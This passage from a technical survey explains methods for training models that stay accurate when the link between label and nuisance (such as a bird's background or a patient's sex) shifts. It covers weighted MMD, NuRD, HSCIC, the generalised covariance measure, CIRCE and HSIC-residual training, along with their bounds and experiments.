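The weighted MMD also limits how much the error can change on new data. R(z, y) is again the error among cases with nuisance z and label y. If only the link between label and nuisance changes, the error on the new data minus the error on the weighted data is

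Σ_y P(y) · [P_new(Z = 0 | y) − P(Z = 0)] · [R(0, y) − R(1, y)].

The first bracket lies between −1 and 1. Makar and colleagues showed that if the weighted MMD is at most τ, then P(y) · |R(0, y) − R(1, y)| is at most τ for each of the two labels. The error can therefore rise by at most 2τ.

This is because the MMD limits how much the averages of two functions of the representation can differ between the backgrounds. One function is the model's error, and the other is the same error with its sign flipped for one of the labels. Adding the two differences isolates one label, and subtracting them isolates the other.

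Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of photographs with matching backgrounds and 9% of those with mismatched backgrounds. Its error is 7% on the weighted data and 9% if every background mismatches. If we count errors on landbirds as negative, the average error is −2% on water backgrounds and 2% on land backgrounds. The smallest possible τ is therefore 0.04, which guarantees an error of at most 15%.

The proof requires the representation to determine the label exactly, which it does not do for the blurry photographs. It also requires both functions to belong to the class that the MMD compares.

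### Why the penalty can help without a spurious correlation

Even if bird and background are independent in the training data, a model trained on few photographs may pick up chance patterns in the backgrounds. The penalty discourages this. Makar and colleagues call the benefit a "free lunch" because the best stable predictor already has an MMD of zero when bird and background are independent.

Their analysis covers linear models, which multiply the input by a vector w of length at most A. Let Δ be the difference between the average input on water and on land. An MMD of at most τ implies |w · Δ| ≤ τ, so a strong penalty nearly stops the model from using the direction Δ. The possible gap between training error and true error then has the following upper bounds, up to terms that both share:

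- without the penalty, A · √(B₁² + B₂²) / √n;
- with it, (A · B₁ + τ · B₂ / ‖Δ‖) / √n.

B₂ is the largest size of an input's component along Δ, and B₁ is the largest size of the remainder. If B₂ is twice B₁ and τ is zero, the penalty divides the bound by √5, the same reduction as from having five times as many photographs. The benefit should be greatest when the background fills most of the image and looks very different in the two groups. However, a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, and the experiments passed the photographs through a deep network.

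### Experiments with birds and chest X-rays

Makar and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on their artificial bird photographs, with 1% of the labels for bird and background flipped at random. In one training set, bird and background were independent, and in another they matched 90% of the time. They repeated each experiment 20 times and tested the models on data with a range of match rates.

With independent training data, every method was robust to changes in the match rate, and the penalised models were the most accurate throughout, as the theory suggests. With the 90% training data, the full method did best, especially on the test sets least like the training data. Weighting alone did best among the methods without an MMD penalty. Removing parts of the full method one at a time showed that the weights made the largest difference. Both versions with a weighted penalty beat both versions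 without one.

For these results, the researchers picked 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes and generated variations of them, because many of the original landscapes were ambiguous, such as small ponds reflecting trees. When they used all the original backgrounds instead, the penalty no longer had a clear advantage on independent data, though the full method was still the most robust after training on the 90% data.

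The second experiment used chest X-rays from CheXpert, with sex as the nuisance. The researchers sampled the training data so that 90% of the women, 10% of the men and 30% of patients overall had pneumonia. Healthy women make up 2.5% of such a sample and each get a weight of 7, and the effective sample size is 43% of the data. The table gives the AUROC (also called the AUC), averaged over five runs.

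| Training | Sex and pneumonia unrelated | Like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Penalty without weights | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Weights without penalty | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first and third rows give the most informative comparison: adding the penalty to the weights raised the AUROC under shift by 0.06, with almost no loss on familiar data. Using the penalty without weights gave similar results on the two test sets but was less accurate on both, as expected from the argument about bias.

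Ordinary training should do best on familiar data, so its low score there is suspicious. The standard error of that score was 0.063, about nine times that of the full method, so some of those runs probably trained badly, and the gap of 0.13 under shift may overstate the benefit. In the later test by Makar and D'Amour, ordinary training did best on familiar data, while the weighted penalty did worse there but better on the test sets furthest from the training data.

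### Features that mix label and nuisance

The theory so far assumes that the nuisance does not affect the useful features. In *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the case where it does. In their example, the label is a number, the input is two measurements, and the parameter *a* controls the link between label and nuisance. N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v.

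- Y ~ N(0, 1)
- Z ~ N(aY, 0.5)
- X₁ ~ N(Y − Z, 1.5)
- X₂ ~ N(Y + Z, 0.5)

Reweighting is meant to produce data in which Y and Z are independent, as they are when a = 0. On such data the most accurate prediction of Y is (6X₁ + 10X₂) / 23, which equals (16Y + 4Z + noise) / 23. It gives X₂ more weight because X₂ is less noisy, so some of Z remains. This is harmless while Z is unrelated to Y. But at a = −4, 4Z averages −16Y and cancels the signal, so the prediction is only noise.

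The sum X₁ + X₂ equals 2Y plus noise and contains no Z. The best prediction of Y from this sum is (X₁ + X₂) / 3, whatever the value of a. The table gives the mean squared errors that follow from these distributions. Always predicting zero, the average label, gives an error of 1.

| Prediction | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = −1 | a = −2 | a = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a = 1 (ordinary training) | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.36 | 3.10 |
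| Best for a = 0 (independent data) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| From X₁ + X₂ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Removing the association thus makes the model much more stable, but not stable enough. Adding a marginal penalty would solve this problem, because 16Y + 4Z depends on Z, but other mixed features can satisfy the penalty. For example, a cue might always identify the bird correctly on water but be wrong 60% of the time on land. In the weighted data, it indicates "waterbird" for half the photographs on each background, so it is marginally independent of the background, and it is right 70% of the time. At a new site where nearly all the photographs have land backgrounds, it would be right only about 40% of the time.

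### Requiring that the nuisance add nothing

In both examples, knowing the nuisance would help to interpret the feature. Someone who knew that the bird was on land would trust the cue less. Puli and colleagues therefore require that, in the reweighted data,

Y ⊥ Z | φ(X),

which means that once the representation is known, the nuisance gives no further information about the label. They call such representations uncorrelating. Compared with the conditional independence used so far, φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y, the label and the representation have swapped places.

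The next table applies four requirements to four representations in the bird example.

| What φ(X) records | φ(X) ⊥ Z, original data | φ(X) ⊥ Z given Y | φ(X) ⊥ Z, weighted data | Y ⊥ Z given φ(X), weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of bird | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The background | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Both | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| The cue that misleads on land | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |

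The requirement in the last column allows a representation to contain the background, which can be useful. In the earlier example of the swimming duck, a representation with posture, shape and background meets this requirement, so a model can still use posture on water and shape on land. Puli and colleagues used an example of this kind to prove that the best uncorrelating representation is sometimes strictly better than any representation independent of the nuisance.

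The requirement also comes with a guarantee. If φ(X) satisfies it, then in the weighted data

P(y | φ) = P(y | φ, z) = P(y) · P(φ | y, z) / Σ_y′ P(y′) · P(φ | y′, z).

The right-hand side stays the same when the link between label and nuisance changes. Puli and colleagues showed that, however this link changes, predictions made this way have an average log-likelihood at least as high as guessing from the label frequencies. The permitted representation that is most informative about the label in the weighted data is also the best under every such change. This second result assumes that one permitted representation makes all the others redundant, as a cut-out of the bird would.

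As in the earlier theorems, the label frequencies must stay the same at the new site. If they differ but the new frequencies are known, multiplying each case's weight by P_new(y) / P(y) before applying the method corrects for the difference.

### Training and results

Puli and colleagues' method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NuRD), starts by reweighting the data. It uses the same weight as Makar and colleagues, P(y) / P(y | z), but estimates P(y | z) with a network that predicts the label from the nuisance. If this network memorised its training cases, it would put P(y | z) at 1 for all of them, and the weights would leave the link between label and nuisance in place. To avoid this, they split the data into five parts and weight each part with a network trained on the other four. An alternative to reweighting is to train a generative model to create new images with randomly paired labels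 and nuisances.

The second step trains the encoder. The theory requires only that Y ⊥ Z | φ(X), but a representation of the background alone satisfies this, and training can get stuck there because adding a little information about the bird may raise the penalty by more than it lowers the prediction error. NuRD therefore imposes a stricter requirement by penalising the mutual information between Z and the pair (φ(X), Y). A second network estimates this mutual information by learning to distinguish real cases from cases with shuffled nuisance values.

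If this penalty reaches zero, the pair is independent of Z in the weighted data. That is equivalent to φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y in the original data, because weighting changes how common each combination of label and nuisance is, but not how the representations are distributed within it. In practice, NuRD therefore pushes representations towards the familiar conditional independence and loses the extra accuracy in the duck example.

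The researchers tested NuRD on four problems, with ten runs each. In the three image problems, the link held for 90% of the training cases and was reversed in the test data. The table shows accuracy on the test data.

| Data | Ordinary training | NuRD, reweighted | NuRD, generated | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated numbers | 39% | 58% | 58% | 62%, best linear representation that meets the requirement |
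| Coloured digits | 10% | 75% | 68% | 75%, best possible without colour |
| Waterbirds | 66% | 83% | – | 90%, trained on data without the link |
| Chest X-rays from two sources | 37% | 61% | 41% | 50%, guessing |

For the birds and X-rays, the recorded nuisance was the border of the image, which needs no manual annotation and shares background or scanner effects with the centre. Cropping off the border and training in the ordinary way did not help, because those effects remain in the centre. Accuracy was 65% on the birds and 39% on the X-rays. With a border twice as wide, NuRD reached 81% on the birds, so the exact width mattered little.

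The generated images were less useful. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on them did no better than chance on real photographs, possibly because the generative model had only about 3,000 training examples. The X-rays were only 32 by 32 pixels, and Puli and colleagues say the accuracy is too low for clinical use. They also compared NuRD only with ordinary training, so the image experiments do not show how much of the gain came from the penalty, and most of it could have come from the weights.

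### Nuisances with many values

When the nuisance has several categories, Makar and colleagues suggest either adding an MMD term for every pair of categories or switching to HSIC. If the nuisance is which of ten hospitals the data came from, the penalty would need 45 MMD terms but only one HSIC term. To use HSIC without changing its formula, one can sample each batch from the training data with probabilities proportional to the weights.

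The weights are harder to obtain, because counting combinations is impossible when almost every case has its own nuisance value, as with image borders. One solution is to estimate P(y | z) with a neural network, as NuRD does, but the estimated probabilities have to be accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, and if a network assigns a rare combination a probability of 1% when the true probability is 10%, that combination's weight will be ten times too large.

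Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use permutation weighting instead. They make a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks their link with the nuisances, and train a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of label and nuisance from real ones. Each case's weight is the classifier's odds that its pair is shuffled. For the birds, 1,000 shuffled pairs would include about 250 waterbirds on land, compared with 50 in the real data, so the odds are 5 to 1 and the weight is 5, as before. The method can handle continuous nuisances and several nuisances at once.

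Overlap is harder to satisfy with more nuisances. Ten yes-or-no nuisances and a yes-or-no label have 2,048 combinations, and few data sets contain them all. Zheng and Makar proved that, in anti-causal data, only nuisances that directly affect the input need to be independent of the label, so overlap matters only for those. Their example is detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Camera quality changes the photograph, so it has to be included. A patient's sugar intake can cause the disease but probably does not otherwise change how the retina looks, so it can be left out.

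The method finds the nuisances that matter by testing each one while holding the others fixed. It drops a nuisance if it is independent of the label, or if the image gives no information about it once the label is known. Because such tests are unreliable on whole images, the method first trains a network to predict the nuisances from the image, then runs the tests on the network's predictions.

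## Penalising conditional dependence on small batches

Reweighting makes a marginal penalty usable when the goal is conditional independence. The alternative is to penalise conditional dependence directly. This needs no weights, but it requires comparing examples that share a label, and a small batch contains few of them.

### Splitting a batch by class

When there are only a few classes, the program can split each batch by label, compute HSIC within each class and sum the results. A batch of 64 from the bird data contains about 32 waterbirds, of which about three are on land. In 4% of batches, no waterbirds are on land, so HSIC among the waterbirds is zero whatever the encoder does. With ten equally common kinds of bird, each on its usual background 90% of the time, a batch would have about six birds of each kind. In 53% of batches, any given kind would have no birds on an unusual background.

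Small classes also make the estimate worse. As shown earlier, tr(KHLH)/n² averages roughly (1/n)(1 − a)(1 − b) even when there is no dependence. Suppose the representation is −1 or 1 for waterbirds on water and 0 for those on land, as in the four-photograph example. The true HSIC among waterbirds is then 0.0058. If the representation were instead independent of the background, 32 waterbirds would still give an average estimate of 0.0024, or 41% of that value. Six would give about 0.012, twice that value. The unbiased estimate removes this excess but not the noise, and needs at least four cases per class.

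One remedy is to draw 16 photographs from each combination of bird and background. As with reweighting, this leaves the conditional requirement unchanged.

### Continuous labels

If the label is a number, such as a person's age or the angle of a camera, every case may have a different label. Grouping similar labels into bins leaves some dependence between the label and the nuisance within each bin. Suppose the nuisance Z equals the label Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the labels are spread evenly over bins of width 1. A representation that records only Y satisfies conditional independence, but within each bin it has a correlation of 0.5 with Z. A penalty within bins would push training away from this perfect representation. Narrower bins reduce the correlation but contain fewer cases.

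No method can solve this problem for all data, as Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. They considered statistical tests of whether φ(X) and Z are dependent given a continuous Y. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution with conditional independence, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, for any kind of dependence and any sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time.

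The proof starts with any data in which φ(X) and Z are dependent given Y, and replaces each label's digits after a distant decimal place with the digits of φ(X). This changes the labels too little to affect the test, but φ(X) can now be recovered from the full label. Z then gives no further information about φ(X), so the two are independent given the altered labels. The test may report dependence in the altered data at most 5% of the time, and because its result is the same on the original data, the same limit applies there.

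*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Let φ(X) and Z each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Y plus independent noise. They look strongly dependent, but they are independent given the exact value of Y. When Y is a label with only a few distinct values, all samples in a class share the exact value of Y, so a test within each class remains valid.

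A penalty has to work from the same kind of data as a test, although it doesn't have to keep false alarms below 5%. With a continuous label, no penalty computed from a finite sample can separate allowed from forbidden representations for every possible distribution. Anyone who uses one is assuming that φ(X) and Z change smoothly with Y, so that cases with similar labels can substitute for cases with the same label. This is usually reasonable, since nobody needs a representation that depends on minute numerical differences. He and colleagues also showed that the difficulty comes entirely from estimating averages at each label. Given the exact average features of φ(X) and Z for every value of Y, a valid test could detect any dependence with enough data. The three methods below differ in which of these averages they estimate, and when.

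### HSCIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) is a version of HSIC for a single value of the label. *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Park and Muandet, 2020) defines it as the kernel distance between the actual distribution of the pair (φ(X), Z) at label y and the distribution the pair would have if φ(X) and Z were independent at that label.

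To estimate it from a batch of n cases, the program gives the cases weights that depend on how similar their labels are to y:

w = (K_Y + n·r·I)⁻¹ k_Y(y).

Here K_Y is the table of similarities between the labels in the batch, k_Y(y) is the column of their similarities to y, and r is a small constant that keeps the weights stable. With K and L as the tables for the representation and the nuisance, the squared HSCIC at y is

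Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ − 2 · Σᵢ wᵢ(Kw)ᵢ(Lw)ᵢ + (wᵀKw)(wᵀLw).

If all the weights were 1/n, this would be the familiar tr(KHLH)/n². The penalty is the average of this quantity over the labels in the batch.

The weights come from kernel ridge regression, which here predicts average features from the label. HSCIC needs three such regressions, for the features of φ(X), of Z and of the pair. Two of them involve φ(X), so they have to be refitted on every batch as the encoder changes, using only that batch's data. Park and Muandet proved that the excess error of these regressions shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, if the relationship is smooth enough. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many cases.

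Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022) used HSCIC as a training penalty in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*. They give conditions on the causal graph under which a conditional independence is sufficient for counterfactual invariance, whereas the independences that Veitch and colleagues derived are only necessary. However, their definition of invariance is weaker, because it requires the distribution of predictions, but not each prediction, to stay the same when the nuisance changes. The variable they hold fixed need not be the label.

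### The generalised covariance measure

Shah and Peters proposed a simpler measure whose assumptions are easier to judge. For a representation and a nuisance that are each a single number, one regression f predicts φ(X) from Y and another, g, predicts Z from Y. The program multiplies the two residuals for each case,

Rᵢ = (φ(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ)) · (zᵢ − g(yᵢ)),

and computes T = √n · (mean of R) / (standard deviation of R). Under conditional independence, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, provided mainly that the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This is a mild condition, because each regression can be fairly inaccurate as long as the product of their errors is small.

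For vectors, the measure is the largest absolute value of T over all pairs of coordinates. Shah and Peters chose the maximum because a sum would add up the biases of all the pairs. The maximum suits a test better than a penalty, since each training step would reduce only the pair with the largest value. A penalty also requires repeating the regression from Y to φ(X) for every batch.

The measure detects only covariance that remains after averaging over the labels. It can therefore miss nonlinear dependence, as well as covariance that is positive for some labels and negative for others.

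Behnam and Wang apply HSIC to the two residuals in their method for learning the causal structure, but this can penalise a representation that is already independent of the nuisance given the label. Shah and Peters give an example. Let φ(X) = Y·N₁ and Z = Y·N₂, where Y, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. Given Y, φ(X) and Z are independent. Both have mean zero at every value of Y, so the residuals are φ(X) and Z themselves. These residuals are dependent because both tend to be large in magnitude when Y is far from zero, and their squares have a covariance of 2. HSIC would therefore penalise this representation. To rule out such cases, Behnam and Wang have to assume that the label doesn't change the shape of the random variation.

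### CIRCE

The Conditional Independence Regression Covariance (CIRCE) requires regression only before training, not during it. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, using a 1980 result by the statistician J. J. Daudin.

Daudin showed that φ(X) and Z are independent given Y exactly when E[g · h] = 0 for all functions g of (φ(X), Y) and h of (Z, Y) that average zero at every label. (All functions here must have finite variance.) He also showed that a simpler condition is equivalent:

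E[g(φ(X)) · (h(Z, Y) − E[h(Z, Y) | Y])] = 0 for all g and h.

Only h needs centring, because the centred h averages zero at any given label, so subtracting a constant from g at that label makes no difference. Nor does g need to depend on the label. Since h can still depend on it, we can choose an h that is zero outside a narrow range of labels, which prevents a positive covariance at one label from cancelling a negative one at another.

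In the bird example, let h be 1 for a waterbird on water and 0 for every other photograph. Its average is 0.9 among waterbirds and 0 among landbirds. After centring, h is 0.1 for waterbirds on water, −0.9 for waterbirds on land and 0 for landbirds. Let g be 1 if the representation indicates "waterbird" and 0 otherwise. For the model that uses only the background, the expectation is 0.45 · 0.1 = 0.045. For the model that uses the blurry shape, the expectation is 0.85 · (0.45 · 0.1 − 0.05 · 0.9) = 0. The average of 0.9 doesn't depend on the encoder, so the program can estimate it once from a large sample.

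CIRCE applies this condition to the features of kernels. Before training, the program

1. sets aside M cases, of which it needs only the labels and nuisance values;
2. fits a kernel ridge regression from Y to the features of Z, choosing the kernel width and the ridge constant by leave-one-out error, which a formula gives without refitting.

For each batch of B cases, it then

3. predicts the features of each case's nuisance from its label, subtracts them from the actual features, and fills a table R with the inner products of these residuals;
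4. fills a table K with the similarities of the representations and a table K_Y with the similarities of the labels;
5. computes the penalty

CIRCE = 1/(B(B − 1)) · Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ · (K_Y)ᵢⱼ · Rᵢⱼ.

A pair of cases adds to the penalty when their representations, labels and residuals are all similar. Only K depends on the encoder. Computing R requires only kernels, and random features reduce the computation when M is large. With rich enough kernels, such as Gaussian ones, the penalty's population value is zero exactly when conditional independence holds.

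| Method | Quantities regressed on Y | Repeated for each batch | Dependence it can miss with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSCIC | Features of φ(X), of Z and of the pair | Two of the three | None |
| Generalised covariance measure | φ(X) and Z | φ(X) | Nonlinear dependence; covariances that cancel across labels |
| CIRCE | Features of Z | None | None |

The error of the CIRCE estimate shrinks at the rate

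1/√B + 1/M^((β−1)/(2(β+p))).

β lies between 1 and 2 and is higher when the features of Z change more smoothly with the label. p lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for a Gaussian kernel. In the best case the second term is M^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many held-out cases, whereas a batch four times as large halves the first term. The advantage of CIRCE is that the slow term depends on M, which can be in the thousands, and not on the batch size. If β is close to 1, however, the second term hardly shrinks at all.

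The kernel on the labels also has to be chosen carefully. He and colleagues analysed a case where Y is standard normal and the covariance between the two variables at label Y is proportional to sin(βY) (β has a different meaning here), so the covariance averages to zero over the labels. Their formula is for KCI, an older kernel test that centres both variables, but CIRCE has the same population value when its regression is exact. With linear kernels on the two variables, exact regressions and a covariance of sin(2Y), the formula gives the following values.

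| Width of the label kernel | Measured dependence |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.0007 |
| Unlimited, as in the covariance measure | 0 |

A wide kernel mixes labels with opposite covariances, while a narrow one leaves few pairs to compare. Pogodin et al. reused the kernel from the regression, whose width is suited to predicting Z from Y. He et al. showed that this can be a poor choice for detecting dependence.

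### Experiments with CIRCE

Pogodin and colleagues compared the three penalties on simulated numbers and on images. In the simulations, they held fixed a variable C other than the label. In the first, C was standard normal, the nuisance Z was C² plus noise, and the label was 5Z plus some smaller terms. A network predicted the label from C, Z and a third variable, using 8,000 training cases. To measure invariance, they changed Z and computed the variance of the predictions.

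| Training | Error, case 1 | Variance, case 1 | Error, case 2 | Variance, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0002 | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.258 |
| Covariance measure | 0.198 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| CIRCE | 0.197 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties made the predictions almost perfectly invariant, but the error rose about a thousandfold in the first case. Most of this increase probably comes from the invariance requirement itself, since the label is mainly a multiple of Z and the noise in Z cannot be predicted from C. The three methods also have nearly identical errors. The second case is harder to interpret. The researchers scaled the data to a variance of 1. If this included the label, always predicting the average would give perfect invariance and an error of about 1, so the penalised networks may have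 learned nothing useful.

The methods differed more as the number of dimensions rose from 2 to 20. When Z had many dimensions, CIRCE and HSCIC offered a similar trade-off between error and invariance, while the covariance measure lost more accuracy for the same invariance. When C had many dimensions, HSCIC became steadily worse and failed completely at 20. A likely reason is that each batch had only 256 cases, few of which are close to one another in 20 dimensions. The covariance measure still worked but lost more accuracy than CIRCE.

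The next tests used dSprites, a collection of simple computer-drawn shapes. The label was the shape's vertical position, and the nuisance was related to its horizontal position. Noise added to the vertical position in the image made the horizontal position the more precise cue to the label during training. In the test data, the label and nuisance were unrelated. There were 589,824 training images, used in batches of 1,024, and 5,898 held-out cases.

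In the first version, the horizontal position was Z = Y + ξ, where ξ is normally distributed noise with mean zero. The covariance measure did well here. CIRCE matched it at high penalty strengths and did better than HSCIC.

In the second version, the recorded nuisance was Z = ξ and the horizontal position was Y + αξ², for a small constant α. Since ξ is unrelated to the label, the residual of Z is ξ itself. The residual of the horizontal position is α(ξ² − E[ξ²]). Their covariance is

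α · (E[ξ³] − E[ξ] · E[ξ²]) = 0,

because ξ and −ξ are equally likely, so both E[ξ] and E[ξ³] are zero. This is the four-photograph example with the roles of representation and nuisance exchanged. CIRCE uses nonlinear features of Z. One such feature could be Z², whose residual is ξ² − E[ξ²] and has a positive covariance with the horizontal position.

CIRCE performed best on the test data, followed by HSCIC, and the covariance measure did poorly. The covariance measure's results improved slightly as the penalty became stronger, and Pogodin and colleagues suggest that the encoder may have extracted nonlinear features of the position. This is unlikely because the image is the same for ξ and −ξ, so every feature of it, linear or not, has zero covariance with ξ at each label. A better explanation seems to be noise in the batch estimates, which can act as a general restraint on the network.

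The last test used Extended Yale-B, which contains photographs of 28 people's faces. A pretrained ResNet-18 with three added layers estimated the camera's angle Y, with the direction of the light Z as the nuisance. In the training data, Z was 0.5(Y + Y²) or 0.5(Y − Y²) with equal probability. The training set had 11,405 photographs, and 1,267 were held out. With each method at its best penalty strength, CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC on data without the link between Y and Z. The covariance measure was numerically unstable, a problem the researchers attribute, in the dSprites test, to the way it combines a ratio and a maximum.

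These results favour CIRCE when the nuisance is recorded precisely and has few dimensions, but the networks were small even for 2022. CIRCE did badly in Behnam and Wang's later coloured-digit test.

### When the regression is poor

CIRCE depends on a single regression, and errors in that regression can make it penalise useful information. Suppose that in the bird example the regression predicts that 80% of waterbirds are on water instead of 90%. The centred h is then 0.2 for waterbirds on water and −0.8 for those on land. A perfect bird detector then has an expectation of 0.45 · 0.2 − 0.05 · 0.8 = 0.05, which is more than the 0.045 that the background model had with the correct regression.

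In *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024), Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues derived the general formula. Let m(Y) be the average features of the representation at label Y, and e(Y) the regression's error in the features of Z. Even under conditional independence, CIRCE then has the population value

E[⟨m(Y), m(Y′)⟩ · k(Y, Y′) · ⟨e(Y), e(Y′)⟩],

where Y′ is the label of a second, independent case. The first factor tends to be large when the label largely determines the representation, as in a good predictor. KCI also regresses the representation on the label, which replaces m(Y) with the error of that second regression. If both errors are a tenth of the size of the features, the bias of CIRCE is about a hundred times that of KCI. But KCI would need a new regression for every batch, and with so few cases its error might not be that small.

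In the 2024 experiments, the researchers simulated two variables that were both noisy copies of a third, and tested whether the two were dependent given the third. With 200 test cases, CIRCE kept its false positive rate at the intended 5% only when its regression used 1,000 cases. When the two variables were conditionally dependent, CIRCE's miss rate rose towards 90% as the regression improved, while KCI missed almost none. The researchers suggest that the third variable's influence masked the dependence between the noise terms. A good representation is similar, because most of its variation comes from the label. Nevertheless, He and colleagues describe CIRCE as useful for training, but generally a much worse test.

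There are several ways to reduce the bias:

- Centre the representation's features by subtracting their batch average. In the bird example, this halves the perfect detector's value to 0.025. The centred version of CIRCE was more stable on the face photographs and made little difference on dSprites.
- Use more data for the regression. It needs only labels and nuisance values, so a hospital could add records of patients without scans, if they come from the same population.
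- Subtract an estimate of m(Y) from the representation's features. Pogodin and colleagues proved that subtracting any function of the label leaves the population value unchanged if the regression for Z is exact, so a rough estimate is enough. Their method, SplitKCI, uses two estimates from separate halves of the data so that their errors are less related. They tested it only for hypothesis tests. In training, the estimate would need updating as the encoder changes.

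Using separate data does not entirely remove the problem. Ridge regression tends to flatten peaks, so two regressions trained on different cases can still err in the same direction at the same labels. In one simulation by He and colleagues, a kernel test gave false alarms 21% of the time when the regressions and the dependence being tested involved the same coordinates of the conditioning variable, and 10% of the time when they involved different coordinates. Choosing the label kernel to make the test more sensitive can make the problem worse, because the chosen kernel may detect the regression errors.

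More recent work has reduced the errors but still relies on assumptions. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a test that limits excess false alarms over a finite period if the estimated averages are accurate enough. It gave fewer false alarms than earlier methods on several benchmarks. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) studies what happens when an embedding, a vector computed by a model, replaces the variable to be held fixed. This could happen if the label were a text. Whatever the embedding leaves out can create apparent dependence, and the amount generally cannot be determined from the data, so it is hard to tell real dependence from an artefact without outside knowledge.

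Another option is to avoid the regression and compare cases with similar labels directly. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) does this by applying conditional distance correlation to the model's predictions. Sheng and Sriperumbudur had shown that the underlying conditional distance covariance is a special case of HSCIC, with distances in place of the usual kernels. Computing it directly takes a separate table of pairs for every label in a batch of n cases, or n³ numbers in total. A batch of 1,024 needs about a billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes. One version of DISCO computes the tables for only some of the labels, while the other rearranges the formula to get the exact result with memory proportional to n². Both versions can handle several nuisances at once, and they matched or beat existing methods on six data sets. However, they still have to estimate the dependence near each label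 from a single batch.

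## Working without labels for the nuisance

All the penalties so far compare the representation with a recorded nuisance, so they don't work if nobody recorded the backgrounds of the bird photographs. The photographs and their labels are not enough to identify the nuisance. They contain one cue that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 85% of the time, and these figures don't show which one is the background. A method that works without a record of Z therefore needs an assumption about what distinguishes the nuisance from the useful features.

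### Making the errors independent of the input

Instead of the usual prediction error, Greenfeld and Shalit minimise the HSIC between the input X and the residual Y − h(X), where h(X) is now the whole model's prediction. Mooij and colleagues fitted curves this way in 2009, and Greenfeld and Shalit used the idea to train models that remain accurate on new kinds of input.

They assume additive noise, meaning that Y = f*(X) + ε, where f* is the true function and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of X. The residual is then

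Y − h(X) = [f*(X) − h(X)] + ε.

If h differs from f* only by a constant, the residual is the noise ε plus a constant, which is independent of X. Conversely, if the residual is independent of X, its covariance with f*(X) − h(X) is zero. Because ε is independent of X, this covariance equals the variance of f*(X) − h(X), so h differs from f* only by a constant. Adding a constant to the residual does not change HSIC, so the program adds the average residual to the predictions after training.

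With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising squared error would also find f*. The two losses can select different models when f* is not among those available. Greenfeld and Shalit give an example in which X is 0 or 1, Y = X, and only two models are available: one always predicts 1, and the other predicts X − 0.01. If X = 0 in one case out of 20,000, the first model has a mean squared error of 0.00005 and the second 0.0001, so minimising squared error selects the first. If zeros become as common as ones were, the first model's error rises to almost 1. The second model's residual is always 0.01, so its HSIC is zero and the HSIC loss selects it. With batches of 32, however, only about one batch in 600 would contain a zero, so the HSIC loss computed on a batch would rarely distinguish the two models.

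The guarantee concerns shifts in how common different inputs are. Let w(x) be the probability density of input x in the new data divided by its density in the training data, and let ℓ be any measure of error applied to the residual. If each input has the same distribution of labels in both places, the average error on the new data is the training average of w(X) · ℓ. Since w averages 1 on the training data, the increase in error is

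Cov(w(X), ℓ(Y − h(X))) ≤ M_w · M_ℓ · √HSIC.

Here M_w and M_ℓ limit the norms of w and ℓ in the function classes of the two kernels, and are larger for functions that change abruptly. A low HSIC thus limits the damage from every sufficiently smooth shift at once. (Greenfeld and Shalit omit the square root, but the inequality needs it because they define HSIC as a squared norm.)

They proved a similar bound for the case where the new data come from only one part of the training distribution. Suppose the average error is 0.05 and the part contains 10% of the training cases. All the errors could be in that part, so its average error could be as high as 0.5. If HSIC is zero and a function in the kernel's class describes the part to within 0.01, the bound falls to 0.06.

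This guarantee does not generally cover a change in the link between label and nuisance, because such a change can alter how likely each label is for a given input. In the bird example's training data, a blurry photograph of a bird shaped like a waterbird, with land behind it, has a 39% chance of showing a waterbird, because land is rare behind waterbirds. After the reversal, the chance is 98%. The best predictor on the training data uses the background, and the HSIC loss does not discourage the model from using it.

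If every bird could be identified from its photograph, reversing the backgrounds would change only how common each type of photograph is, and the guarantee could apply. But w would be 9 for photographs with mismatched backgrounds and 1/9 for the rest. A function on images that jumps between these values may have a very large norm, which would make the bound useless.

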